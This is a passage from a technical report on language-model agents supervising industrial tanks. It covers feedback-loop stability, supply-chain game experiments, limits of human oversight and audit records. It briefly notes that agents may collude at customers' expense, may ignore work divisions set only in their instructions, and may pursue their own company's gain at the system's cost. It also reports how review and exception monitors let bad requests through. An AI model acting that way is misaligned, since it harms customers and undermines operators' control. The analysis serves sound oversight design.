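This is the single-agent equation with *nk* in place of *k*, so the deviation dies out only if *nk* is below 1. With *k* = 0.4, *nk* is 0.8 for two agents and 1.2 for three.

| Review | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
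|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent (°C) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Two agents (°C) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.30 | −0.38 | −0.14 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Three agents (°C) | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.70 | −0.58 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

With two agents, the swings shrink by about 11% per review (√0.8 ≈ 0.89), but with three they grow by 9.5%. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this growth, because each passes with a wide margin. The step limit of 1 °C isn't enough to detect it either. Up to review 7, no agent makes a move equivalent to more than 0.4 °C, and the three together could shift the product by the equivalent of 3 °C per review without any exceeding its limit.

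### What each remedy does to the sum

The simplest remedy is to assign each deviation to one agent. If only the temperature agent corrects overcooking, the sum falls to 0.4. The rule has to cover the measured quality as well as the setpoints, because each agent in the example already had its own setpoint. The plant can then no longer use the other two adjustments, so engineers may want the feed agent to take over when the temperature setpoint reaches its lower limit.

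A shared gain limit keeps all three agents working but makes each one's corrections smaller. To avoid swings, their gains must add up to no more than 0.25, or about 0.083 per agent. If one agent fails, the loop only corrects more slowly. If someone adds agents without lowering the limit for each, the loop stays stable with up to eleven in total, though it starts to swing. Ordinary software would have to calculate or scale the moves, as with a single language-model agent.

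A coordinator can collect the three proposals, average them and apply the result as one correction. The sum is then 0.4, regardless of the number of agents. But if collecting the proposals takes an extra review, the data are two reviews old when the correction takes effect, and the limit on the sum drops from 1 to 0.62.

The agents can also tell one another which moves are under way. If each agent subtracts all the moves the laboratory has not yet measured, it is in effect working with current data, and the limit rises to 2.

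| Arrangement | Sum with three agents | Sum with four | Stable if the sum is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| One owner per deviation | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Gain limit of 0.083 each | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Averaging coordinator, one review slower | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.62 |
| Agents share moves in progress | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2 |

Sharing moves stops working at five agents, when the sum reaches 2. It also relies on every agent reporting the move that actually reached the plant, after any reduction by a safety filter.

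### Conflicts, shared errors and false inputs

Ren and colleagues list differing objectives and inconsistent information among the reasons industrial agents make conflicting decisions. Suppose a quality agent aims for 80 °C and an energy agent for 78 °C, and at every review each may move the same setpoint by 0.4 of the gap between its current value and the agent's target. The setpoint settles at 79 °C, where one agent keeps asking for 0.4 °C more and the other for 0.4 °C less. Because these requests cancel out, the operator sees a steady temperature and no sign of the conflict. When the energy agent goes offline, the setpoint climbs to 80 °C and the operator can't see why.

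Agents that run on the same model can also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose twenty tanks share one boiler, and each tank's agent makes an error that typically changes the tank's steam demand by 10 kg an hour. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is typically √20 × 10 ≈ 45 kg an hour. If all twenty agents misread the same supplier notice in the same way, the total is 200 kg an hour. A boiler with 100 kg an hour to spare would usually cope with the independent errors but not with the shared one. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026), a scheme for governing AI agents in businesses, recommends using different underlying models where a shared failure would be serious.

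One agent's output can also become another's false input. Suppose a faulty sensor leads the agent on tank 6 to write "feed contaminated" in a shared log. The agents on tanks 7 and 8 read the entry, lower their setpoints and record why. An agent on tank 9 then finds three entries that seem to confirm one another, although all of them come from one bad reading. Telukunta and colleagues measure this kind of spread by the average number of further errors that each error causes. If that number is *m* and stays below 1, a single error leads on average to

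$$1+m+m^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-m}$$

errors in total, including itself. That is 2 errors for *m* = 0.5 and 10 for *m* = 0.9, and above 1 the sum has no limit. They suggest labelling each entry in a shared memory with its origin, giving it an expiry time and restricting who may write. With origin labels, software could count the three entries as one piece of evidence.

### Agents in simulated supply chains

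Several groups have tested language-model agents that depend on one another in the beer game, the stock-keeping exercise that Trumpler and colleagues used to study autonomy. Small changes in customer demand can cause increasingly large swings in orders at each company further from the customer, which is called the bullwhip effect. One common cause is that a company overlooks goods already on their way and orders again, the same mistake as correcting the tank twice for one deviation. The bullwhip ratio is the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand, so a ratio above 1 means that the company amplifies the swings.

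*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) ran a related four-company game with three small models: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. Each model played six 12-period games, three of which included a fire at the supplier. Without the fire, the average ratio was between 7 and 18 for the retailer and between 13 and 130 for the supplier at the far end. Two of the models often ordered nothing for a while and then placed a large order. A textbook ordering formula also amplified demand, with ratios of about 6 and 41, so the models were not the only cause of the amplification. Results also varied widely between reruns. In one game with the fire, GPT-6 Luna's supplier had a ratio of 8 in the first run and 134 in the second, with identical customer demand. Three games per condition are far too few to show how a particular model handles a fire.

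Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, studied this variation by playing the same 25-week game 30 times with each model. The small model Qwen-3 4B had an average cost of 1,585 and a worst run of 2,847. GPT-5 mini averaged 3,927, with a worst run of 8,644. Even when the researchers fixed customer demand at 4 units a week, orders differed between runs, and the differences grew up the chain and over time. Asking the model 100 times for each order and taking the most common answer did not help. Long and colleagues put this down to systematic mistakes, such as neglecting goods in transit, that recur across the answers.

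#### Sharing information

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, compared supply chains whose agents saw only their own company's data with chains whose agents also saw the other companies' stock and unfilled orders. They ran 32 games of 20 periods for each arrangement. Order variance grew along the chain for all four models, and sharing the data reduced it.

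| Model at all four companies | Mean order variance, without → with sharing | Median, without → with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.4 → 20.2 | 18.7 → 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.4 → 17.7 | 12.3 → 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.5 → 40.4 | 23.1 → 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 31.4 → 13.7 | 13.9 → 11.9 |

For GPT-5, sharing cut the mean by 56% but the median by only 14%, so it mostly prevented extreme swings. People show a similar pattern. According to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), Croson and Donohue found in 2006 that sharing stock data among human players reduced the bullwhip effect but didn't eliminate it.

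Long and colleagues found that what the agents share matters a great deal. Telling every company the current customer demand cut costs by 7% for Qwen-3 4B, 18% for GPT-5 mini and 25% for Llama 4 Maverick. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of its volatility made the stronger models do worse than with current demand alone. Data on stock and goods in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse, which seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues. The difference may come from the models, the instructions or the demand pattern, and neither experiment can separate these. In a plant, engineers would therefore have to test whether each additional signal helps.

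#### Improving one agent at a time

Jiang and colleagues also replaced one of the four agents with a stronger reasoning model. When the stronger agent ran the wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer, it lowered that company's costs but raised the total for the chain. The game scored each company on its own costs, so the agent was doing what the rules rewarded. Sharing stock data removed the problem.

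Long and colleagues found something similar when they trained Qwen-3 4B with reinforcement learning. One shared model, trained on the experience of all four companies, cut the average cost from 1,585 to 952 and halved the relative variation between runs. Four separate models, each trained only on its own company's costs, did worse than the untrained model, which Long and colleagues attribute to training without system-wide costs. But their best shared model also learned from each company's own later costs, so pooling experience may have mattered more than changing the goal.

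Capping each company's spending at twice total customer demand cut the untrained model's relative variation from 26% to 12% and the cost of its worst run by 45%. A plant could similarly cap the total change that a group of agents may make in a day.

#### Stronger models and a shared warning

Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested four more capable models (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol) on ten sequences of customer demand. In normal weather, the models' average bullwhip ratios were below 1 at every company. Language-model agents therefore don't always amplify swings in demand, and better models may remove much of the ordinary bullwhip effect.

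Coordination failed when all four companies received the same warning that a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing a port. The port lay between the factory and the importer, so only the importer had a direct reason to stock up. Joo and colleagues first tested this with an ordinary ordering formula on 1,000 demand sequences. When only the importer added the expected shortage to its target stock, the supply chain's cost rose by only 0.9 units. When all four companies added it, the cost rose by 62.8 units, more than the typhoon's own expected cost of 57.7. The companies nearer the customer had pulled stock away from the importer just before the importer needed it. The test used no language model, so a better model at each company would not necessarily fix this coordination failure.

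The language-model agents mostly stocked up at every company, even though their instructions showed where the port was. The warning raised the average cost by 17 for Terra, 26 for Sol, 62 for Opus and 169 for Sonnet, but ten sequences establish the increase only for Opus and Sonnet. The Sonnet agents gave the least weight to goods already on order. Their wholesaler kept ordering from an importer that could not restock, and the importer's backlog tripled. A low-pressure alarm from the boiler could have the same effect on the tanks if every agent responded by heating its tank early.

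### Coordinators, negotiation and fixed priorities

When the boiler can't supply all twenty tanks, the system needs a way to divide the steam. A coordinator can collect every tank's needs and divide it, the agents can negotiate among themselves, or engineers can set priorities in advance. For example, a tank in the middle of a batch could get steam before an empty one that is warming up.

| | Speed | If a part fails | How easily a person can follow it |
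|---|---|---|---|
| Central coordinator | Waits for the slowest reply, then makes one decision | All tanks lose coordination, or all receive the same wrong decision | One record holds each decision and its inputs |
| Negotiation | Several messages for each agreement | The other agents can carry on, but may wait for an answer | The reasons are spread over many conversations |
| Fixed priorities | Almost immediate | Little effect if local controllers hold the rules | The rule is known beforehand, but may not fit an unforeseen case |

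A coordinator crash does limited harm at this level because each inner loop holds its last setpoint. A coordinator that keeps running on a wrong boiler reading is more dangerous because it sends the error to all twenty tanks, so each tank still needs its own limits.

The best evidence for negotiation comes from *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (Jannelli, Schöpf et al., 2024), which simulated a chain of three companies with Gemini 1.5 models. Neighbouring agents exchanged proposals until they agreed on an order. This cut the bullwhip measure by 33% for the smaller model and 66% for the larger one, compared with agents that shared information and used a calculation tool but did not negotiate. The agents usually settled on an average. The company nearer the customer opened the conversation and tended to hold firm, which happened to help because it had better information about demand. Jannelli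 and colleagues ran each arrangement only once, with models now more than two years old, so the percentages are a weak guide to what current agents would do.

Negotiation may also be too slow. At three minutes per message, four messages take 12 minutes, which is longer than the tank's review interval. The number of possible conversations grows quickly as agents are added, since twenty agents form 190 pairs. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes that each agent negotiate only with those it directly depends on. For twenty tanks in a row, this leaves 19 pairs. The paper also treats any agreement as a request that a separate authority must approve, because two agents can agree on something plant rules forbid.

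Fixed priorities suit conflicts that engineers can foresee. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* describes a design by Nogueira and Skogestad in which each control loop has its own language-model agent. Ordinary software settles every conflict over a limit by fixed priority, regardless of the models' output. Nogueira and Skogestad demonstrated the design on a single ventilation system. Software has to enforce the priorities because an agent may ignore a division of work that exists only in its instructions, as happened in Liu and colleagues' conveyor trials.

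If the tanks suddenly run short of steam, fixed priorities seem the right choice because they are fast and an operator can predict them. A coordinator could plan the next few hours, since there is time to gather information. Negotiation makes most sense where nobody has authority over all the agents.

### Agents that belong to different companies

Engineers can impose a gain limit or a priority only on agents that their own company controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes deployments by how much authority the parties share. One organisation may govern every agent, several may agree on shared rules, or the agents may interact on public networks with no common authority. With less shared authority, a plant owner has fewer ways to inspect, limit or stop the other agents, and some failures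 are beyond any single organisation's control.

Suppose the steam comes from a neighbouring company, whose agent raises the price when demand is high. The tanks' agents then cut their steam use, the price falls, and they all start heating again. Half of this feedback loop is in another company, so the plant's engineers can't slow the neighbour's agent down or measure how strongly it reacts. They can limit how fast their own tanks change their total steam use, and ask for a contract that limits how often the price may change.

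Incentives make coordination harder. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, a stronger agent at one company saved that company money but raised the total cost for the supply chain. A real company would have good reason to keep such an agent. Its partners might not learn where the extra swings came from unless the contract required the companies to share data or part of the total cost.

Agents might also collude to benefit their own companies at customers' expense. The rules of Amar's game forbade side payments, and the agents had a public message board. A keyword search found no proposed payments in any game. This is only mildly reassuring, because the search could have missed proposals in unusual words, and the agents were told in their instructions that the game recorded violations.

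### Does requisite variety limit human oversight?

Even well-coordinated agents may produce more situations than a person can handle. According to the law of requisite variety, which the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s, a regulator needs a different response for each disturbance that requires one. An operator who can only close the steam valve can deal with a tank that is too hot, but not with one that is too cold.

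Telukunta and colleagues apply this law to people who supervise AI agents. The variety of the agents' behaviour grows rapidly with the number of agents, their tools and their authority, while human capacity stays the same. They conclude that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially", and propose the condition

$$V_{\text{human}}\times G\ \ge\ V_{\text{agents}}$$

*V* stands for variety, and *G* is the factor by which the supervisor's tools multiply what one person can handle, for example by sorting alerts or passing on only the exceptions. The condition must hold at the busiest moment. If an operator could properly judge 12 decisions an hour, the 120 decisions from twenty tanks would require *G* to be at least 10. Doubling the tanks to forty doubles the decisions but raises the number of pairs that might interact from 190 to 780. Telukunta and colleagues therefore warn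 that a company that gets better at deploying agents will outgrow its oversight sooner, unless it improves that oversight at the same time.

The argument is weaker than it sounds, because there can be far more combinations of states than responses the operator needs. If each of twenty tanks can be either normal or too hot, there are 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million, but if the tanks don't affect one another, the operator needs only one response per tank. The combinations matter when tanks interact, so separating the tanks reduces the variety the operator has to handle. Splitting them into four groups of five that share nothing leaves 40 pairs that can interact instead of 190. One response can also cover many different errors. Switching off an agent and returning to 80 °C works whether the agent misread a document, made an arithmetic mistake or has a model that stopped answering.

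Telukunta and colleagues also state the law in terms of entropy *H*, a measure of how unpredictable something is:

$$H(O)\ \ge\ H(A)-H(A\mid O)$$

*A* is the agents' behaviour and *O* is the oversight system's behaviour. The right-hand side is the information that *O* and *A* share, which can never exceed *H*(*O*). The condition therefore holds for every possible overseer, even one that never does anything, for which both sides are zero, so it can't show that any form of oversight fails. The version with *G* can be false, but testing it requires first deciding what counts as a distinct behaviour, such as whether setpoints of 80.1 and 80.2 °C are one or two.

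The law gives good reason to think that a person can't keep checking every action as the number of agents grows. It doesn't show that human oversight in general can't scale, and Telukunta and colleagues don't claim that it does, since *G* exists to close the gap. But a large *G* means that software selects which decisions the operator sees. If it passes on 12 out of 120, the operator never sees the other 108, and a bad one among them goes through unless an automatic limit stops it.

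## Keeping people able to supervise and take over

Even if software cuts the operator's queue from 120 decisions an hour to 12, the operator still has to judge those 12 well and run the tanks if the agents fail. That means noticing a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and doing it before the harm occurs.

Suppose the feed pump stops while a tank is at 84 °C. The alarm sounds after 12 minutes, and the tank reaches 95 °C ten minutes later. An operator who relies on the alarm might need 1 minute to find the right screen, 5 to work out that the pump has stopped, 1 to decide what to do and 2 to open an emergency cooling valve. The cooling then takes another 3 minutes to have an effect. The total is 12 minutes, so the tank passes 95 °C before the cooling works. The trip can't help because the steam is already off. If a flow alarm sounds as soon as the pump stops, the operator has 22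 minutes for the same steps.

The 5 minutes for understanding are the least certain part of this sum. They depend on how closely the operator has been following the tank, and an agent that usually does well gives the operator less reason to follow the tank closely.

### What automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic case that automating a process can make its operators' job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operators. Operators then have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails, often with little support for either task.

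Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while beginners made it oscillate around the target. An expert who has only watched for years may control the process like a beginner. On the tank, such an operator could cause the same swings as an agent that corrects too strongly, and would then struggle to tell whether the fault or the corrections caused them. Operators also take over mostly when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

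Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who first looks at the tank when the alarm sounds has ten minutes to understand its state before it reaches 95 °C.

According to the attention research that Bainbridge draws on, even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Operators therefore need alarms to alert them to problems, but they may not notice when an alarm is broken. Making them write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

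Bainbridge also saw a problem with asking people to check decisions that a computer makes better than they do. They can't verify each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If they must check the details, the computer has to use methods and work at a pace that they can follow. A language-model agent that decides every ten minutes and explains its reasons in words may meet this condition for one tank but not for twenty.

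She worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. This concern applies directly to industrial agents. An agent can do the daily work that retiring operators leave behind, but new operators then get less of the practice that made the old ones good.

Later experiments largely support her. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. For the tank, this is the step from "the product is overcooked, probably because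 the feed has changed" to "lower the setpoint to 79 °C".

But more automation sometimes helps the operator. Bainbridge describes a study by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. In another study by Ephrath, computer help made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

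### Experiments with AI advice in simulated control rooms

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of help on a simulator of a formaldehyde plant. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering master's students, and analysed the results of 87. The first of four groups had paper procedures and an unfiltered alarm list. The second had paper procedures and alarm prioritisation, which filters out less important alarms. The third had prioritisation and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had the same plus an AI adviser that detected faults early and listed the recovery steps.

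Each participant handled three faults. An error was defined as a plant shutdown or, in the third scenario, the reactor reaching its highest temperature alarm.

| Fault | Effect of adding alarm prioritisation | Effect of adding AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | Fewer alarms, no significant change in errors | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, no significant change in errors |
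| Nitrogen supply fails | No significant changes | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, milder consequences, no significant change in errors |
| Reactor may overheat, with a flood of alarms | Fewer errors (p = 0.034) | More alarms acknowledged, no significant change in errors (p = 0.176) |

The AI adviser made people faster when the fault was fairly simple, but had little measurable effect in the alarm flood, where they needed help most. Alarm prioritisation, a much older technique, reduced errors there. Both results are uncertain. Amazu and colleagues made about thirty comparisons to test prioritisation, so one or two could fall below p = 0.05 by chance. The last two groups also had 21 people each, so the experiment would usually fail to detect even a drop in the error rate from 40% to 20%.

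*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 people with and without AI advice on the same simulator. The people with advice reacted and recovered faster, followed the procedures more accurately and reported a lower workload. But they scored lower on questionnaires about their awareness of the situation, although the abstract reports that awareness increased. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures. The plant's final condition was about the same in both groups, but the group without advice did better on a score for how well they had stabilised the system.

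Bainbridge would have predicted this combination of faster responses and weaker awareness. However, Abbas and colleagues averaged the three scenarios and compared the groups on a chart without significance tests. Their two groups also match the last two in the larger study, so the papers probably share participants and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Abbas and colleagues summarise a more favourable study from nuclear power, in which 32 graduate students used software that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. Errors and decision time each fell by 25%, and mental workload fell too. In all three experiments people made the final decision, so none shows how well they would take over from an agent that had been acting alone. The adviser in the formaldehyde plant combined a probability model built by experts with a reinforcement-learning controller. It was not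 a language model, so the results don't show how operators respond to a fluent but wrong explanation.

#### How well students stand in for operators

Researchers often use students because operators are hard to recruit. *Real-Time Fatigue Monitoring Using sEMG and HRV Sensors for Industrial Operators* used 23 male students, with an average age of about 20, because licensed nuclear operators have little time for laboratory work between shifts and training. It acknowledges that students' endurance and stress responses differ from those of professionals, which limits how far the results apply. *Rapid Mental Workload Detection of Air Traffic Controllers with Three EEG Sensors* instead recruited 41 licensed controllers, on the grounds that inexperienced students had made earlier data less accurate. The controllers still worked on a simulator, because researchers can't vary real air traffic for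 an experiment.

Students are reasonable participants for testing whether a screen is readable or a procedure is quick to find, and they may be reasonable stand-ins for newly hired operators. They can't show how skill fades, because they don't have years of manual practice. The formaldehyde scenarios lasted 15 to 18 minutes, less than the half hour after which attention fails. The participants also knew they were in an experiment, whereas an operator on a night shift may have seen nothing unusual for a month. Short student experiments therefore probably underestimate the problems that Bainbridge described.

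### How many agents one person can review

Suppose each of the twenty tank agents makes six decisions an hour and half of them need approval. If a proper review takes 2 minutes, the total is

$$20\times 3\times 2 = 120\ \text{minutes of review per hour}$$

That would take two people who did nothing else. An operator who can spend half of each hour on reviews can handle 15 requests an hour, which covers five agents.

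The reviewer will also miss some bad requests. If *R* requests arrive each hour, a fraction *q* of them are bad and the reviewer catches a fraction *c* of those, the average time between misses is

$$T=\frac{1}{R\,q\,(1-c)}$$

If the operator gets 15 requests an hour and 1% are bad, a reviewer who catches 80% of the bad ones lets one through about every 33 hours, and one who catches 40% lets one through every 11 hours. If the plant instead sends this operator the requests of all twenty agents, each review gets 30 seconds. If the catch rate then falls to 40%, a bad request gets through every 2.8 hours.

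The 80% and 40% are assumptions, and a plant's real figure could be lower than its engineers expect. Range limits and simulations have already removed the obvious mistakes, such as a setpoint in Fahrenheit, so the bad requests that reach the reviewer look reasonable. They are also rare. If 1% of 15 requests an hour are bad, one arrives about every 7 hours, or roughly once a shift, among more than a hundred good ones.

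A better agent makes bad requests even rarer, which may weaken the reviewer's attention. Suppose the share of bad requests falls from 1% to 0.1% and the reviewer's catch rate drops from 80% to 40%. A bad request then gets through every 111 hours instead of every 33, so the plant is still better off. But the review now contributes much less, and a safety case based on the old 80% catch rate would be wrong.

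Engineers could measure how often operators catch bad requests by adding known bad ones to the queue and using software to stop them from reaching the plant. Bainbridge thought that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. Adding only a few test requests a month, and telling operators that such tests exist, might avoid this loss of trust.

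The average also doesn't show peaks in requests. If steam pressure drops and all five agents ask for approval at once, the last waits 8 minutes before its review begins. With twenty agents, the last would wait 38 minutes, longer than it takes to spoil a batch at 88 °C.

### Four forms of supervision

A person can supervise agents by approving each action, approving a plan in advance, reviewing only the requests that software flags as exceptions, or letting the agents act while keeping the right to stop them. To compare the workloads, suppose that each agent submits one plan per eight-hour shift and that each plan takes 10 minutes to review. Suppose also that software flags 6 of the 60 hourly requests as exceptions, and that these take 5 minutes each because they are harder.

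| Form | Review time for twenty agents | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 120 minutes an hour | The person approves without checking, or too late |
| Approve plans | 25 minutes an hour | The plant changes after the approval |
| Supervise by exception | 30 minutes an hour | Software does not flag a bad request |
| Right to stop | No fixed amount | Nobody notices in time, or nobody dares to stop the agent |

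Approving plans gives the operator time to think. Bainbridge concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers but are less effective under time pressure. For example, an operator might approve a plan to hold 80 °C until noon and then move to 82 °C for a new batch of feed. If the feed is late, the plan no longer fits, but the agent still has permission to carry it out. Each plan should therefore include the conditions under which its approval ends, and ordinary software should check them.

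Supervision by exception checks requests twice. If the software flags 90% of bad requests and the reviewer catches 80% of those, together they catch 72%. With twenty agents, a bad request then gets through about every 6 hours, or once per 119 hours of running for each agent. When a careful reviewer sees every request from five agents, the rate is one per 167 hours for each agent. Supervision by exception is somewhat weaker for each agent but covers four times as many. A less visible drawback is that the reviewer sees only strange cases and may lose a sense of what normal ones look like.

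Giving people the right to stop the agents takes the least effort, and its value is the easiest to overestimate. Zhang includes mechanisms for override, escalation and audit in the definition of agent-run manufacturing. Zhang also argues that, for accountability, people should keep setting objectives and auditing results however capable the agents become. But these mechanisms are useful only if someone is ready to use them, and some operators at ENEOS Materials were unsure whether they were allowed to. Bainbridge knew of a plant with the opposite problem, where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual.

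For the twenty tanks, approving plans and reviewing exceptions would together take 55 minutes of every hour, too much for one operator who also has other work. Two operators could share the work, or the engineers could widen the range in which the agents act alone. Every arrangement should give operators the right to stop the agents, since adding it takes almost no effort.

### Alarms and handover displays

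Agents can add to the alarm load they were meant to reduce. CISA warns that false alarms from AI distract operators, increase their mental load and can lead to further human error. If each of the twenty agents raises one false alarm per shift, the operator gets one every 24 minutes, or 420 a week. If a real fault occurs once a week, an operator who assumes every alarm is false will be right more than 99% of the time.

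Alarm prioritisation is the obvious remedy, given its results in the formaldehyde simulator. If the boiler loses pressure, the operator should get one alarm about the boiler, with the twenty tank alarms grouped beneath it. Engineers have to define these groups in advance, and a wrong one can hide a separate fault in a tank.

Software could also detect when an operator is struggling. Abbas and colleagues trained a statistical model on alarms, process readings and participants' on-screen actions. In the alarm flood, it predicted with 95.8% accuracy which participants would fail, often well in advance. A control room could use such a warning to call a second person. But the data came from fewer than fifty people facing the same fault, so the accuracy would probably be lower in a real plant.

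Good automation can also hide a fault until it is too late. Suppose scale builds up in the tank's steam jacket, so the steam heats the liquid less well. The controller keeps the temperature at 80 °C by opening the steam valve from 40% to 90% over several weeks. When a load of cold feed arrives, the valve can open only another 10 percentage points, and the operator takes over a tank already close to its limit. Bainbridge called this camouflage and recommended that automatic systems also monitor for unusual movements of this kind. She added that automation should fail obviously, so an agent that has lost its connection should not leave the screen looking normal.

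A handover display should therefore show the operator taking over the tank not only the temperature but also the setpoint in force and who chose it, recent moves whose effects the laboratory has not yet measured, and how far the valve is from its limit. The time left at the current rate of warming would also help. The agent's own explanation should appear only if it is reliable enough.

Bainbridge also advises against making operators page through several screens for a single decision. She relays a suggestion to wire the main readings directly to their own displays, so that operators can still see them if the computer fails. Operators must also know which tasks the computer is still doing. If the agent on tank 6 is off but the one on tank 7 is still adjusting the steam supply they share, the operator running tank 6 is working against adjustments that the screen doesn't show.

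Operators once took 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for the process, and no display can replace that time. Where the plant allows less, an automatic fallback has to act first, and the operator takes over once the tank is steady.

### Practice in running by hand

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that is impractical. A basic simulator is enough to teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

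Running the tank by hand can mean three different things. Without the agent, an operator chooses the setpoint and the PI controller still holds it. Without the PI controller, the operator moves the steam valve from the control room. Without the central control system, someone has to read a local gauge and turn a valve at the tank. An operator who practises only the first will not be ready for the other two.

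With twenty tanks and three shifts a day, the operators could run a different tank without its agent for an hour each shift, reaching each tank about once a week. The product from that hour may be slightly worse, and the plant should count this as part of the agent's cost.

A recent survey suggests that few industrial sites are sure they could run by hand for long. The State of ICS/OT Security Survey, which the cybersecurity training company SANS (2026) presented on 10 November, asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could maintain safe production beyond 48 hours without central SCADA or DCS control (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure*). An industry coalition reported that month that only 15% could fully do so (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).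 Another 34% answered "partially", and 40% did not know (Zorz, 2026).

The figure therefore concerns losing the whole central control system to a cyberattack, not losing an AI agent. A plant that couldn't cope with that might still run well without an agent, since its inner loops would keep working. The 15% also doesn't mean that the other 85% would fail, because the largest group didn't know. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, adds that seven vendors sponsored the survey, several of which sell tools for monitoring industrial networks. The answers are also the respondents' own estimates. An earlier SANS survey found that 56% of organisations had practised a plan for reduced or manual operation during a cyber incident, but a plan for reduced operation may not last 48 hours.

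The 40% who don't know are probably the most useful part of the result, because they suggest a lack of testing. Hinton reports that only 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. In a separate, smaller survey of senior security executives, everyone who answered expected production to continue if the company's business IT were fully compromised, though this was an easier question. Plant managers and frontline operators would have to run the plant by hand, but the executives reported that only 58% of their incident drills required them to attend, compared with 83% for IT security staff.

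Many sites also depend on a few experienced people. Zorz reports that 68% of respondents said losing one or two veterans would delay their response or create severe operational risk. An agent could make this dependence harder to see, because the plant would run normally after the veterans retired and problems would appear only when it had to run without the agent.

The example plant could run a planned trial to find out how many tanks one operator can safely hold by moving the valves from the control room. If one operator can hold four, two operators on a night shift could keep eight tanks running, and the plant would need a procedure for shutting down the other twelve.

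## Recording and explaining what the agent did

An operator taking over a tank and an engineer investigating a bad batch the next day both need to know what the tank's agent did. Suppose the laboratory's data link freezes, so the agent on tank 7 keeps receiving the same result, which shows overcooked product. The agent lowers the setpoint by 0.5 °C at each of four reviews, from 80 to 78 °C, the lowest it is allowed to go. The product comes out undercooked, though still saleable.

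The engineer needs three kinds of information to investigate, and people often call all of them transparency. The first is a record of events, which contains what the agent read, what it proposed and what reached the tank. The engineer can use it to establish that the agent, not an operator, moved the setpoint, and that all four moves relied on one sample. The second is an account of reasons, which would explain why the agent kept correcting instead of questioning a result that had not changed for half an hour. The third is knowledge of how the system works, which covers the agent's data sources, instructions, training and known weaknesses. The engineer needs it to find out whether the agent ever receives sample times, and whether the agents on the other nineteen tanks would make the same mistake.

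A plant can record what an agent did without explaining why. For example, a log of every valve move by Yokogawa's distillation controller wouldn't include the reasons for those moves.

### A record of one setpoint change

Pieter van Schalkwyk and Sean Whiteley, in *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, argue that engineers should be able to restore the whole situation in which an agent made a decision, including equipment status, active limits and recent history. For the third of the four moves on tank 7, a record might look like this:

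| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Readings at 10:27:00, proposal at 10:29:58, setpoint change at 10:30:01 |
| Agent identity and version | Quality agent for tank 7, model version 5.1, instructions version 12 |
| Inputs and their quality | Tank 79.1 °C (good); feed 15.0 °C (good); steam valve 39% (good); laboratory result "overcooked", sample time 09:57 (good) |
| Proposed action | Lower the setpoint from 79.0 to 78.5 °C |
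| Stated reason | "The latest laboratory result shows overcooked product" |
| Checks | Permission: pass. Range 78–82 °C: pass. Step of at most 1 °C: pass. Simulation: pass |
| Approver | Nobody at the time; standing permission for 78–82 °C, version 4, from the process engineer |
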